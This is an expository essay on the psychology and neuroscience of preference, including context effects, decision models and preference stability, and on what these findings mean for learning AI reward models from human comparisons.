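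Yang and Lynn's *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 types of product. Only 11 reliably produced it, significantly fewer than expected from the studies' statistical power. The effect was much smaller when pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions distinguished the options.

Joel Huber and his co-authors, who had discovered the effect, replied that a decoy will have little influence on people who already have a clear preference, such as someone who likes apples much more than oranges. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) point out that research on the effect had studied only people who were close to indifferent between the main options. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, adds that the effect is unlikely when people don't notice that the decoy is worse. But he maintains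 that it often occurs in well-designed studies and in real markets, especially when price is one of the attributes.

These replies may explain the results with fruit and jelly beans, but they don't fit the experiments on bets as well. Frederick and colleagues showed some participants the same bets with each chance of winning drawn as the shaded part of a wheel instead of written as a percentage. The attraction effect disappeared, with 34% choosing the risky bet without the decoy and 35% with it. Participants rarely chose the decoy in either version, so they had apparently noticed that it was worse. The wheels didn't make the split between the main bets more one-sided either, since the risky bet was less popular when people saw percentages. But how a group splits is only indirect evidence of how strongly its members prefer one bet to the other.

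One explanation is that numbers encourage people to calculate exchange rates between attributes. Suppose one car does 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, a second does 35 and costs $35,000, and a third does 36 and costs $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first and second cars but $7,000 between the second and third, so the third car makes the second look like a bargain. But numbers alone do not seem to be enough to produce the attraction effect. When Frederick and colleagues asked people to estimate the probabilities on the wheels before choosing, it still did not appear.

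The attraction effect may not require numbers. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three experiments that presented the options as points on a scatterplot. Two gave good evidence of the effect and one was inconclusive. But Trendl, Stewart and Mullett found no effect in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (2020). The evidence best fits an effect that depends on people being able to compare the options attribute by attribute. Annotators who read two or three long answers usually can't do this easily, so the effect is probably weak in their judgements. It might be stronger if the screen also showed numerical ratings for each answer's accuracy and clarity.

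### Context effects in feedback on AI

Few researchers have tested this directly. Studies of annotation more often vary the question than the set of options. For example, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) mentions that irrelevant alternatives can influence choices, but the checks it proposes for preference data involve repeating items, rewording them, reordering them and testing whether annotators interpret the criteria alike.

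Bakshi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, mainly for the similarity effect. They analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. These votes can't show what happens when a third option appears, but they can test Luce's rule, which gives each model a single score. Under that rule, a model's results against other models determine how often it should beat a close relative. Llama 3 70B should have beaten the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of votes that were not ties, but it won 64.7%.

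Votes between related models were generally more one-sided than the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from their scores. For two versions of the same model, votes were as one-sided as the formula predicts for a score gap 37% larger, so a model predicted to win 70% of the time would win 76%. The figure was 26% for models of different sizes from the same generation, and 12% for other models from the same company. This is probably because related models share many quirks. If a voter dislikes bullet points and both answers are full of them, her dislike cancels out and she judges the answers on the few details that differ. When the models are unrelated, her tastes can push her vote in either direction, which brings the results closer to even.

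Differences between voters could produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the votes which explanation is right. The pattern also had little effect on the leaderboard. Correcting for related models moved no model by more than three places, because 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. But the pattern does affect the comparison a developer cares about most, between a new version of a model and the one it replaces.

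To test larger menus, Bakshi and colleagues used four language models as judges to choose the best of two or three answers. When a near-copy of answer A replaced an unrelated answer, the odds that the judges chose the remaining answer over A rose by about 11%. Comparing choices within each prompt reduced the increase to about 3%, which could be due to chance. Some of the larger figure may come from pooling prompts, since related models tend to do well on the same ones. Because the judges were language models, their choices are also weak evidence about human annotators.

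RLHF often uses pairs of answers from a single language model, which are very closely related. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that the Bradley–Terry formula may therefore misjudge the gaps between them. In an older dataset of summaries, human judgements of pairs from the same model were 17% more decisive than the formula predicts, but the pattern was not clear in the part of the data that the original researchers used for training.

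### Judging options together and singly

Seeing two options separately rather than together can reverse which one people value more. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller dictionary and $27 for the larger one. But when separate groups saw only one dictionary each, they offered $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger. Everyone answered in dollars, so a change in the form of the answer can't explain this reversal, as it could for Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals between choices and prices.

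Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad. When they see the two dictionaries together, they learn that one has twice as many entries, and this outweighs the torn cover.

In another of his experiments, from 1998, people seem to have judged better when they could compare the options. One set of dinnerware had 24 intact pieces, and a larger set had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one, $32 against $30, but people who saw only one set offered $33 for the smaller and $23 for the larger.

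An annotator who compares two answers about a medicine may notice that one lists eight drug interactions and the other five. If she rates the shorter list by itself, she may not realise that anything is missing, but she will notice clumsy prose. Annotators should therefore give more weight to attributes that are hard to judge alone, such as completeness and factual accuracy, when they compare answers than when they rate them separately. Bansal and colleagues' results partly fit this prediction, since their annotators put more weight on accuracy when comparing answers than when rating them.

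However, some of the conflict between the two methods is probably due to random variation, because the annotators also disagreed with each other when they answered the same question. One person's comparison matched the majority view of three other people only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie called by only one side counted as half a match.

Comparisons tend to produce more agreement than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92 when annotators compared pairs, and at between 0.71 and 0.87 when they gave ratings. Annotators also differed in how they used the rating scale, with one giving the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and another 81% of the time. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't require annotators to agree on what each score means.

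But greater agreement does not show that comparisons measure what matters to users. A chatbot's user normally sees one answer, like the people who saw only one dictionary. Annotators comparing two answers may reward a difference that she would never notice. If the difference is an error in medical advice, the developer should still train on the comparison, because the error can hurt her even if she doesn't notice it. But if one answer is just phrased slightly more elegantly, ratings of single answers may better predict how much she will like the result.

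### Red wine with meat, white wine with fish

The value of an attribute can also depend on the option's other attributes. For example, a diner might prefer red wine to white with meat, but white to red with fish. By contrast, the price of a car is usually preferentially independent of its colour, since most people prefer a cheaper car whether it is blue or green.

An additive score values a meal by adding a number for the food, f, to a number for the wine, w. To represent her preference with meat, it must satisfy

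f(meat) + w(red) > f(meat) + w(white)

The number for meat cancels out, so red wine must have a higher number than white. The same reasoning with fish gives the opposite result:

f(fish) + w(white) > f(fish) + w(red)

No pair of numbers for red and white wine satisfies both conditions, but the diner's preferences can still be complete and transitive. She might rank meat with red first, then fish with white, then meat with white, then fish with red. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would represent this ranking. She therefore has a utility function for meals, but it can't be a sum of separate utilities for food and wine.

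Adding scores with fixed weights also assumes a constant rate of exchange between attributes. Someone may always prefer more detail and fewer errors in an answer, which satisfies preferential independence. But she may accept one extra error for another page of detail when the answer is one page long, and refuse the same trade when it is ten pages long.

### Adding scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

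A standard reward model gives one score based on the prompt and the whole answer, so it can learn that the value of detail depends on the request. The problem arises when a developer scores several attributes separately and adds the results.

Suppose a system scores answers from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, then ranks them by a weighted sum of the two scores. When a user asks for a bread recipe, a clear answer gets 9 for helpfulness and a garbled one gets 3, while both get 9 for harmlessness. The clear answer should rank higher, so helpfulness needs a positive weight. When another user asks how to make a poison, the helpfulness scores are the same, but both answers get 1 for harmlessness. The garbled answer is now better because it is less likely to help anyone hurt people, yet the positive weight still ranks the clear answer higher. No fixed weight on helpfulness ranks the answers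 correctly in both cases, because the value of helpfulness depends on whether the request is harmful.

A developer could keep adding the scores by redefining the attributes. If the garbled poison recipe got 8 for harmlessness instead of 1 because it doesn't work, the totals would be 11 for the garbled answer and 10 for the clear one. But the harmlessness score would then depend on how useful the answer was, so the developer would no longer be judging the two attributes separately.

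Annotators find it difficult to judge one attribute of an answer separately from the others. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this by showing them answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers are irrelevant, but they should be about as fluent and detailed as the model's other answers. Annotators still gave them lower scores on criteria unrelated to the prompt, which suggests that their overall impression of an answer influenced how they judged each attribute.

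Another solution is to make the rule conditional. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. Training used the safety score if the prompt was likely to elicit unsafe answers or if the answer's safety score fell below a threshold, and otherwise used the helpfulness score, rather than simply adding the two. Helpfulness therefore counted only if an answer met a minimum standard of safety.

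### Conditional preference networks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, among the alternatives to a single utility function. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and his colleagues developed them around 2000. A CP-net is a diagram with one node for each attribute and an arrow from one attribute to another if the first affects how the person ranks levels of the second. Each node has a table of preferences. For a diner who also prefers meat to fish when the wine is the same, the network has an arrow from food to wine and these tables:

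| Attribute | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Food | None | Meat over fish |
| Wine | The food is meat | Red over white |
| Wine | The food is fish | White over red |

Each row applies when everything else about the meal is equal. Comparing two meals means finding a chain of single changes that leads from one to the other, each an improvement according to the tables. For example, fish with red wine improves when the wine changes to white, again when the fish changes to meat, and again when the wine changes back to red. The network therefore ranks the meals, from worst to best, as fish with red, fish with white, meat with white, and meat with red.

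A network can also leave some options unranked. Suppose the diner prefers cake to fruit for dessert whatever else she eats. The network then can't compare meat with white wine and cake to meat with red wine and fruit. The first meal has the better dessert and the second has the better wine, so no chain of improvements leads from one to the other. An additive score would have to place one meal above the other or make them equal, even if the diner had never considered how to trade dessert against wine.

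For an AI assistant, a CP-net could record that a user prefers a detailed answer to a short one when she is studying, and the reverse when she is driving. Finding the best option is easy if each attribute is settled after the ones that affect it. Comparing two arbitrary options can be much harder, because the chain of single-attribute changes between them may be long. Someone also has to decide which attributes to include, which is harder for an essay than for a dinner. A CP-net also doesn't record how strongly the user prefers one thing to another, so it can't determine whether a large gain in usefulness is worth a small chance of a dangerous answer.

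## How the mind produces a choice

A CP-net may not rank a meal with better wine against a meal with better dessert, but a diner still has to order one. She might order the first on Monday because she happened to think about wine, and the second on Tuesday because she thought about dessert. Psychologists and neuroscientists have built models of the steps that lead from a question to an answer. If something in those steps stays constant while the answers vary, an AI system might be able to learn that instead.

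### Accumulating evidence

Many models treat a decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a person choosing between A and B keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each moment's evidence pushes the total up if it favours A and down if it favours B, with some random variation. She chooses A when the total reaches a threshold, +a, and B when it reaches −a. The drift, r, is the average push. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas for a simple version:

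P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2a·r)]

average time = a · tanh(a·r) / r

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, so a theory of how people choose leads to the same formula that developers use for annotators' choices. It also includes the threshold, which represents caution. If the drift is 0.4, a person with a threshold of 1 chooses A 69% of the time. Raising her threshold to 3 increases this to 92%, but she takes more than six times as long to choose. Someone who contradicts herself may therefore be in a hurry rather than unsure what she wants.

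Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, explains the drift by shifts in attention between attributes. Suppose laptop A beats laptop B by 2 on quality and loses by 2 on price. A shopper who spends 60% of her time thinking about quality and the rest on price has an average drift of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4, towards A. If she spends 40% of her time on quality, the drift is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, towards B. With a threshold of 1, her chance of choosing A falls from about 69% to about 31%, although she values quality and price the same as before.

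In 2008 Carrie Armel and her colleagues tested whether attention affects choices by showing people one of two foods for longer than the other. People chose the food shown longer more often if it was appealing and less often if it was unpleasant, so attention seems to have amplified an existing like or dislike. Slovic describes a 1989 experiment in which a computer recorded how long people looked at each part of a bet. People who reversed their preferences had spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. The difference was small when people didn't reverse their preferences.

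Decision field theory also predicts that the attraction and compromise effects weaken when people have to hurry, because in the model the competition between similar options takes time to build up. If the effects came from mental shortcuts, time pressure should strengthen them. In experiments with time limits, the effects have weakened.

### Consulting memory

According to query theory, people work out what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions, such as why they should keep a mug and why they should take money for it. The order of the questions affects the value they settle on, because recalling answers to one makes it harder to recall answers to the next.

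In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan tested whether the value people place on something depends on the order in which they consult their memories. People who own a mug typically ask at least twice as much to sell it as people without one would accept instead of receiving a mug. The two groups recalled different reasons, and these reasons predicted the values they gave. Changing the order of the questions could eliminate the gap, and could also produce a similar gap among people who did not own a mug. On this account, the value a person places on a mug can change even when her memories of mugs and money stay the same.

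Decision by sampling, a theory proposed by Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown in 2006, doesn't assume that people have a stable scale of value. A person judges a sum by comparing it with other sums that come to mind, and its value is the fraction of those sums that are smaller. Suppose an employee gets a bonus of £500 and remembers bonuses of £100, £200, £300, £400 and £1,000. Her bonus is larger than four of the five, so its value is 0.8. If she then hears that colleagues got £600, £700, £800 and £900, her bonus is larger than four of nine, and its value falls to 0.44. To make these judgments, she only needs to remember examples and tell which of two sums is larger.

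The theory could explain loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. If someone has recently seen gains spread evenly up to $40 but losses only up to $20, a $12 gain is larger than 30% of the gains and a $12 loss is larger than 60% of the losses, so the theory predicts that the loss will carry more weight. Lukasz Walasek and Stewart varied these ranges in 2015 and reported loss aversion, no loss aversion, or the reverse, depending on the ranges. In 2021, Quentin André and Bart de Langhe argued that the estimates were misleading because the groups had faced different bets. Walasek, Stewart and a colleague conceded that the usual measure of loss aversion was unreliable, but maintained that the range people had seen affected their willingness to accept bets. There is therefore stronger evidence that context affects choices than that it can make loss aversion disappear.

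### Relative and imprecise values

Divisive normalisation is an idea from the study of vision, where a neuron's response to a bright spot depends on how bright the surroundings are. Applied to choice, it divides each option's value by the total value on offer plus a constant, σ:

normalised value of i = v(i) / [σ + Σ<sub>j</sub> v(j)]

Suppose two snacks have values of 10 and 8, and σ is 1. Their normalised values are 0.53 and 0.42, a difference of 0.11. Adding a third snack worth 6 reduces them to 0.40 and 0.32, a difference of 0.08. The order is unchanged, but if the brain's signals are equally noisy in both cases, the person will more often choose the second-best snack by mistake.

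In 2013, Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported that people chose less reliably between the best two snacks when the third was more valuable. Sebastian Gluth and his colleagues did not find this effect in 2020 in two preregistered experiments, one of which was a direct replication. But people did look more at the third option when it was more valuable.

Brain recordings suggest that neurons adapt to context without necessarily changing what an animal prefers. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, neurons that track the value of an offer respond less steeply when monkeys face a wider range of values. This alone would bias their choices, but changing the range did not affect their preferences, so something in the decision circuit must correct for it. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*,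 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains repeatedly reported how much they valued snacks. Signals at some sites followed the value of the current snack, while signals at others also depended on the value of earlier snacks.

According to the theory of cognitive imprecision, people may have quite simple preferences but represent the options noisily in their minds. Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford argue that the brain compensates for this noise by pulling its estimates towards the amounts it has come to expect. For example, a woman who expects sums of about $10 might treat $20 as if it were $17.40. She then values an even chance of $20 at $8.70 and takes a certain $10 instead, although she cares equally about every dollar. If the same distortion applies to all sums, she will always require a prize about 2.4 times the certain payment to accept the gamble.

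In Khaw, Li and Woodford's experiment, people chose between a guaranteed payment and a 58% chance of a larger one. As the researchers' theory predicts, people's willingness to gamble depended mainly on the ratio of the two sums and hardly on their size. An economist who assumed that people perceive the amounts accurately would conclude that they dislike risk. If the theory is right, much of that apparent dislike comes from a distortion in how people perceive numbers, and an AI system that learned it as a preference would be acting on a perceptual bias.

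### Whether the brain computes values

Most of these models describe the mind as comparing quantities, but a model can predict choices even if the brain doesn't calculate those quantities. Neuroscientists have looked for evidence of them mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes.

In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between goods. They inferred the value of each good from the monkeys' choices. If a monkey was indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B, for example, A was worth three times as much to it per drop. Some neurons responded to the value of an offer and others to the value of the option the monkey chose, regardless of where the options appeared or how the monkey had to move.

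A second paper by the same researchers, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (2007), reported that some neurons also encoded a good's value in the same way whatever the alternative was. Harvard University's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this to a diner whose response to steak is the same whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. If such neurons determined people's choices, they could help explain why those choices are often transitive.

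Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that people usually choose without computing values on a common scale, though the brain can do so when necessary. Someone who needs to travel can choose a car over an orange without calculating what either is worth. Someone looking for a flat can compare several on price and then location, without giving any an overall score. Simple rules of this kind can reproduce many choices that economists explain with utility functions, including the Allais preferences.

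Hayden and Niv also question what the neurons represent. A neuron that seems to respond to value might instead respond to which juice is offered, how much attention the monkey pays to it, or the monkey's preparation to act, because all of these can vary with value. In a 1999 study, neurons responded weakly to an option paired with a better one and strongly to the same option paired with a worse one. They think this looks more like a record of which option the monkey prefers than a measure of how much each is worth.

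Hayden and Niv propose instead that people and animals learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal could learn to always take the third action and remember nothing about how good the others are. In a 2015 experiment they cite, people learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. When they later chose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to choose the losing one. This makes sense if they had learned to choose the better option in each pair, but not if they had learned what each option was worth. Normalisation could also explain the result, since people could have learned each option's value relative to the other in its pair.

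Experiments that change neural activity best answer the objection that the evidence is only correlational. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), weak electrical stimulation raised the value monkeys placed on individual offers and biased their choices predictably, while stronger stimulation made their choices more erratic.

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used even weaker currents while two monkeys saw one offer of juice and then another. Stimulation made the monkeys' choices less consistent only when it came during the second offer. It changed neither the relative value of the juices nor the monkeys' response times. Since a monkey can compare the offers only once it has seen both, Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the region helps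 to compare values.

Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results. Switching off the orbitofrontal cortex in mice made their choices more variable, and they fell back on habits such as repeating their previous choice. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that switching off the middle part of the region had no effect on rats' choices. They had found the same for the outer part in an earlier study. The same procedure did disrupt the rats' behaviour in another task, so it evidently worked. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, conclude that rats use the values represented in this region to learn from outcomes rather than to choose.

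According to a rival theory, the orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of a task, such as which rule currently applies, and value is only part of that structure. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, points out that animals with damage to the region can still learn which objects bring rewards, which is hard to explain if the region stores the objects' values. Padoa-Schioppa answers that the values animals use to choose may differ from those they use to learn. Barack describes the debate as ongoing.

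The stimulation experiments are strong evidence that this region influences some choices between juices. They don't show that the brain puts careers, friendships and juice on one scale. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test of whether neurons respond to a new combination of two 0.1 ml offers in the same way as to a single 0.2 ml offer. In 2021 they knew of no experiment that had tested this. Even if neurons did respond this way, the brain might compute each value when it is needed rather than store it, so finding value neurons would not show that a person's preferences exist before anyone asks about them.

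### What stays constant

These models and experiments leave three possibilities open. People may have a fixed value for each option, which they report with some random error. They may instead have fixed priorities, such as how much they care about quality and price, and combine them anew for each choice. Or they may have neither and improvise.

Chater defends the last view in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that there is nothing to discover about what Anna Karenina really wanted beyond what Tolstoy wrote, and that the same is true of real people. He supports this with a visual illusion. When researchers use an eye tracker to replace all the text on a screen with x's, except for a few words where the reader is looking, she still thinks she sees a full page. She sees each word as soon as she looks for it, so she assumes it was there all along. Chater believes people make the same mistake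 about their desires, because an answer comes to mind as soon as they ask themselves what they want.

He thinks people remember how they have acted and interpreted things before, and draw on these precedents each time they improvise, much as judges draw on earlier cases. This would explain why people are fairly consistent rather than random, without assuming they have hidden desires. A system trained on someone's past choices might therefore predict her well by learning the same precedents, but it would not have uncovered a deeper preference that explained those choices.

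The three accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Attention moves from quality to price | Memory of past choices fades |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | The person favours the same option, perhaps with more errors | Her choices stay consistent |
| Fixed ingredients | Her choices shift by an amount that her earlier choices predict | Her choices stay consistent |
| Improvisation | Her choices shift, but no fixed set of weights predicts how far | Her choices become less consistent |

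The experiments on attention and question order are evidence against fixed values for whole options. They fit better with the idea that people care a fixed amount about each attribute of an option, but they don't establish it. To establish it, a researcher would have to estimate how much a person cares about each attribute in one setting, use eye tracking to measure her attention in another, and then predict her choices there. Collins and James's results give some reason to doubt this would work, since their estimates of how cautious people were about risk did not carry over from one method to another.

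The evidence on memory is more awkward for Chater. In 2008 Andrea Halpern and her colleagues asked people with Alzheimer's disease to judge paintings twice, two weeks apart. Their preferences were about as stable as those of healthy people of the same age, although they did not remember the paintings. Chater could reply that unconscious traces of the first session guided their judgments in the second. But the more he relies on unconscious traces that produce stable responses, the harder it is to distinguish his view from the view that people have stable ingredients for their preferences. Judging paintings is also an easy case, since people can respond to colours and faces without weighing competing considerations.

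Fixed ingredients seem most likely for familiar attributes such as taste, money and comfort. Chater's view, like Slovic's, is more plausible for questions where a person has few precedents to draw on, such as how much privacy to give up for a more useful AI assistant.

### Resource rationality

If people use shortcuts and noisy estimates, it is tempting to conclude that they choose irrationally. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths argue that many biases instead come from making good use of limited time, memory and attention. On their view, which they call resource rationality, the best strategy s is the one that gives the best result after subtracting the cost of thinking:

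s* = arg max<sub>s</sub> { E[U(result of s)] − cost(s) }

Suppose a person's first guess at what a bet is worth is $8 too high, and each further step of thought halves the error. Every dollar of error costs her a dollar, and each step takes effort she would pay $1.50 to avoid. The first step saves $4 and the second saves $2, but the third would save only $1, so she should stop after two steps even though her price is still $2 too high. This could explain why people adjust too little when they price a long shot.

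In 2022, Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin tested a related prediction, that a brain with limited precision should most accurately represent the amounts it encounters most often. When they varied how often different payoffs appeared, people's choices were more sensitive to the more frequent ones. People also compared those numbers faster and more accurately.

Other behaviour fits resource rationality less well. Hayden and Niv mention the time people spend choosing between brands of tuna, which is worth far more than any money they save. The theory can explain this if people don't know in advance how little the choice matters, but it is flexible enough to make almost any behaviour look optimal. Researchers rarely measure the effort of thinking directly, so they could assume whatever amount fits the behaviour. The theory is therefore most convincing when it predicts how behaviour will change, as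 in Frydman and Jin's experiment.

Lieder and Griffiths's approach also can't settle whether people have coherent preferences, because its formula already includes a utility function, U. It explains how someone with definite goals could give inconsistent answers. If Chater is right that people improvise without any such underlying goals, it is unclear what the shortcuts are supposed to achieve. Where people do have such goals, researchers can use the approach to infer them from imperfect choices.

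### Response times as a sign of preference strength

Accumulation models are useful in reward learning because the time someone takes to choose contains information that the choice does not. With a threshold of 1, a person whose drift is 3 chooses A 99.8% of the time, and one whose drift is 4 chooses it 99.97% of the time. A developer would need thousands of comparisons to tell them apart by their choices alone, but the second person takes about a quarter less time on average. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the drift is the average choice divided by the average time.

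Sawarni and colleagues used this relationship to design a training method that needs less data than ordinary preference learning, especially when preferences are strong. The method estimated rewards more accurately in their tests, including one based on a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. However, they simulated the choices and response times with the model their method assumes, so the results show what developers could gain if annotators behaved like that model.

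*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that an annotator's faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. The method ranks choices from fastest to slowest separately for each annotator, so it doesn't treat a quick reader as someone with strong opinions. With simulated response times, it matched a standard Bradley–Terry model with 61–83% as much data.

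It did not help with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons of language model answers by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this was because the workers also had to explain their choices and judge each answer on several criteria, so the recorded times included much more than the decision. Agreement between the four people who judged each pair was a better signal. Using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points and let the model match the standard one with about 30% fewer comparisons. Asking annotators whether their preference was clear or slight raised the score by only 0.6 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

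Response times have been more useful in a simpler task, choosing between payments at different dates. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that using them in one such experiment contributed to predictive accuracy and changed the estimates of people's preferences.

Response times could also help when annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of them slightly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 3 in the other direction. With a threshold of 1, A wins about 51% of the comparisons, although the average drift is 0.55 towards B. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using response times to estimate this average even when the developer doesn't know which annotator made which choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses them to adapt a reward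 model to different types of people. But averaging drifts assumes that a given drift reflects the same strength of preference in everyone, and someone may answer quickly because she is decisive or careless rather than because she cares a lot.

Even for one person, a fast choice shows only how strongly she leaned towards an option at that moment. If the laptop shopper spends 90% of her time thinking about quality instead of 60%, her drift towards A rises from 0.4 to 1.6 and she decides about 40% faster. A system that relied on response times would infer that she liked A much more than before, although only her attention had changed.

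## Whether preferences last over time

The laptop shopper's choices can change within seconds as her attention moves. An AI system may act on a person's preferences months after learning them, so it also matters whether they last. Suppose a user tells an assistant in January that she prefers detailed answers and in June that she prefers short ones. She may have a stable preference but vary at random in how she reports it, in which case the assistant should average her answers. She may have changed her mind for good, in which case it should follow the later answer. Or she may want detail whenever she is planning to study and brevity whenever she has to start reading. She will then keep reversing predictably, and neither averaging her answers nor following the latest one will help.

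### Test–retest reliability

Psychologists measure stability by asking the same people the same questions twice and correlating the answers. The result is called test–retest reliability. A correlation of 1 means that people keep exactly the same positions relative to each other, and 0 means that their first answers are no help in predicting their second. If people's underlying views stay the same, the expected correlation is

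reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance of random error)

Suppose that people's views on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that random error adds a standard deviation of 10 to each answer. Reliability is then 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. If the standard deviation of people's views is only 10 points, reliability falls to 0.5, although each person is as steady as before. A low correlation between earlier and later answers can therefore mean that people have similar views rather than unstable ones. The correlation can also stay high when views change, for example if everyone's answers rise by 10 points.

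Random error and lasting change both lower the correlation between people's earlier and later answers, so researchers need at least three rounds of questions to tell them apart. Random error lowers the correlation by the same amount whether the rounds are two or four years apart, but lasting changes accumulate, so they should lower it more as the interval grows.

### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse used this reasoning in 1964 to analyse interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On many policy questions, the correlations between interviews were low, but people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did, so they had evidently not been changing their minds gradually. The clearest case was a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Converse closely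 reproduced the pattern by assuming that a minority held fixed opinions and everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin.

Answers from people who have no opinion are called non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey lets people say they don't know.

In 1975 Christopher Achen replied that the changes in people's answers came largely from the questions. Someone whose view has not changed can give different answers to a vague question with a few crude options. After Achen statistically estimated and removed this error, the correlations over time were high. The error was hardly smaller among educated or politically interested people, who should have had fewer non-attitudes.

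Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported Achen in 2008 by averaging each person's answers to many questions about the same subject. The averages were much more stable than the answers to single questions. If each question has a reliability of r, the average of n equally good questions has a reliability of n·r / [1 + (n − 1)·r]. The average of ten questions with a reliability of 0.4 each therefore has a reliability of 0.87.

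These results show that many people have steady general leanings, such as towards more or less government spending. They don't show that people have an opinion about each policy, because averaging cancels out random guesses as well as errors caused by bad wording. Achen's method has a similar limitation, since it treats any answer that doesn't persist as error, whatever caused it. In AI training, each comparison between two answers resembles a single survey question. Averaging many comparisons may show that an annotator generally likes concise answers, even if she had no real preference in half of the cases.

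### Attitudes to risk

Economists often treat willingness to take risks as a basic preference that should be stable. In 2017 Renato Frey and his colleagues tested this by giving 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Some asked people how willing they were to take risks, and others asked how often they did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The rest were laboratory tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. About six months later, 109 of the participants completed the measures again.

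People's descriptions of themselves were far more stable than their choices in the laboratory. A person's descriptions also tended to agree with each other, but someone who took risks in one laboratory task often avoided them in another.

One explanation is that people have a stable general disposition, which they can report because they have seen themselves make many decisions. A laboratory task samples only a few unfamiliar decisions, so random error affects the result more. Self-reports might instead be stable because people remember what kind of person they think they are. But self-reports probably reflect more than self-image, since Thomas Dohmen and his colleagues found in 2011 that Germans' answers to a general question about risk predicted whether they held shares, smoked or were self-employed.

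A person's attitude to risk can stay stable while their ranking of particular gambles changes. An AI system might learn that a woman is cautious and still be unable to predict which of two investments she would choose.

### Preferences that reverse as a reward draws near

Some changes over time are predictable. Many people would rather have $100 in 40 days than $60 in 30 days, but would take the $60 if they could have it immediately. The usual explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which the present value V of an amount A after a delay of D days is

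V = A / (1 + k·D)

Here k measures impatience. If k is 0.1, the two payments have the following values as the first one approaches:

| Days until the $60 | Days until the $100 | Value of the $60 | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | $15 | $20 |
| 5 | 15 | $40 | $40 |
| 0 | 10 | $60 | $50 |

The person plans to wait for the $100, is indifferent five days before the $60 arrives, and then takes the $60. This happens because a ten-day wait matters much more to her when it starts now than when it starts in a month. Under exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, each day of delay reduces value by the same percentage. At 4% a day, a ten-day wait always reduces $100 to about $66. That is more than $60, so she would prefer the $100 however far away the payments are.

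In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had office workers choose a snack a week in advance and let them choose again when it arrived. Many who had first chosen a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one.

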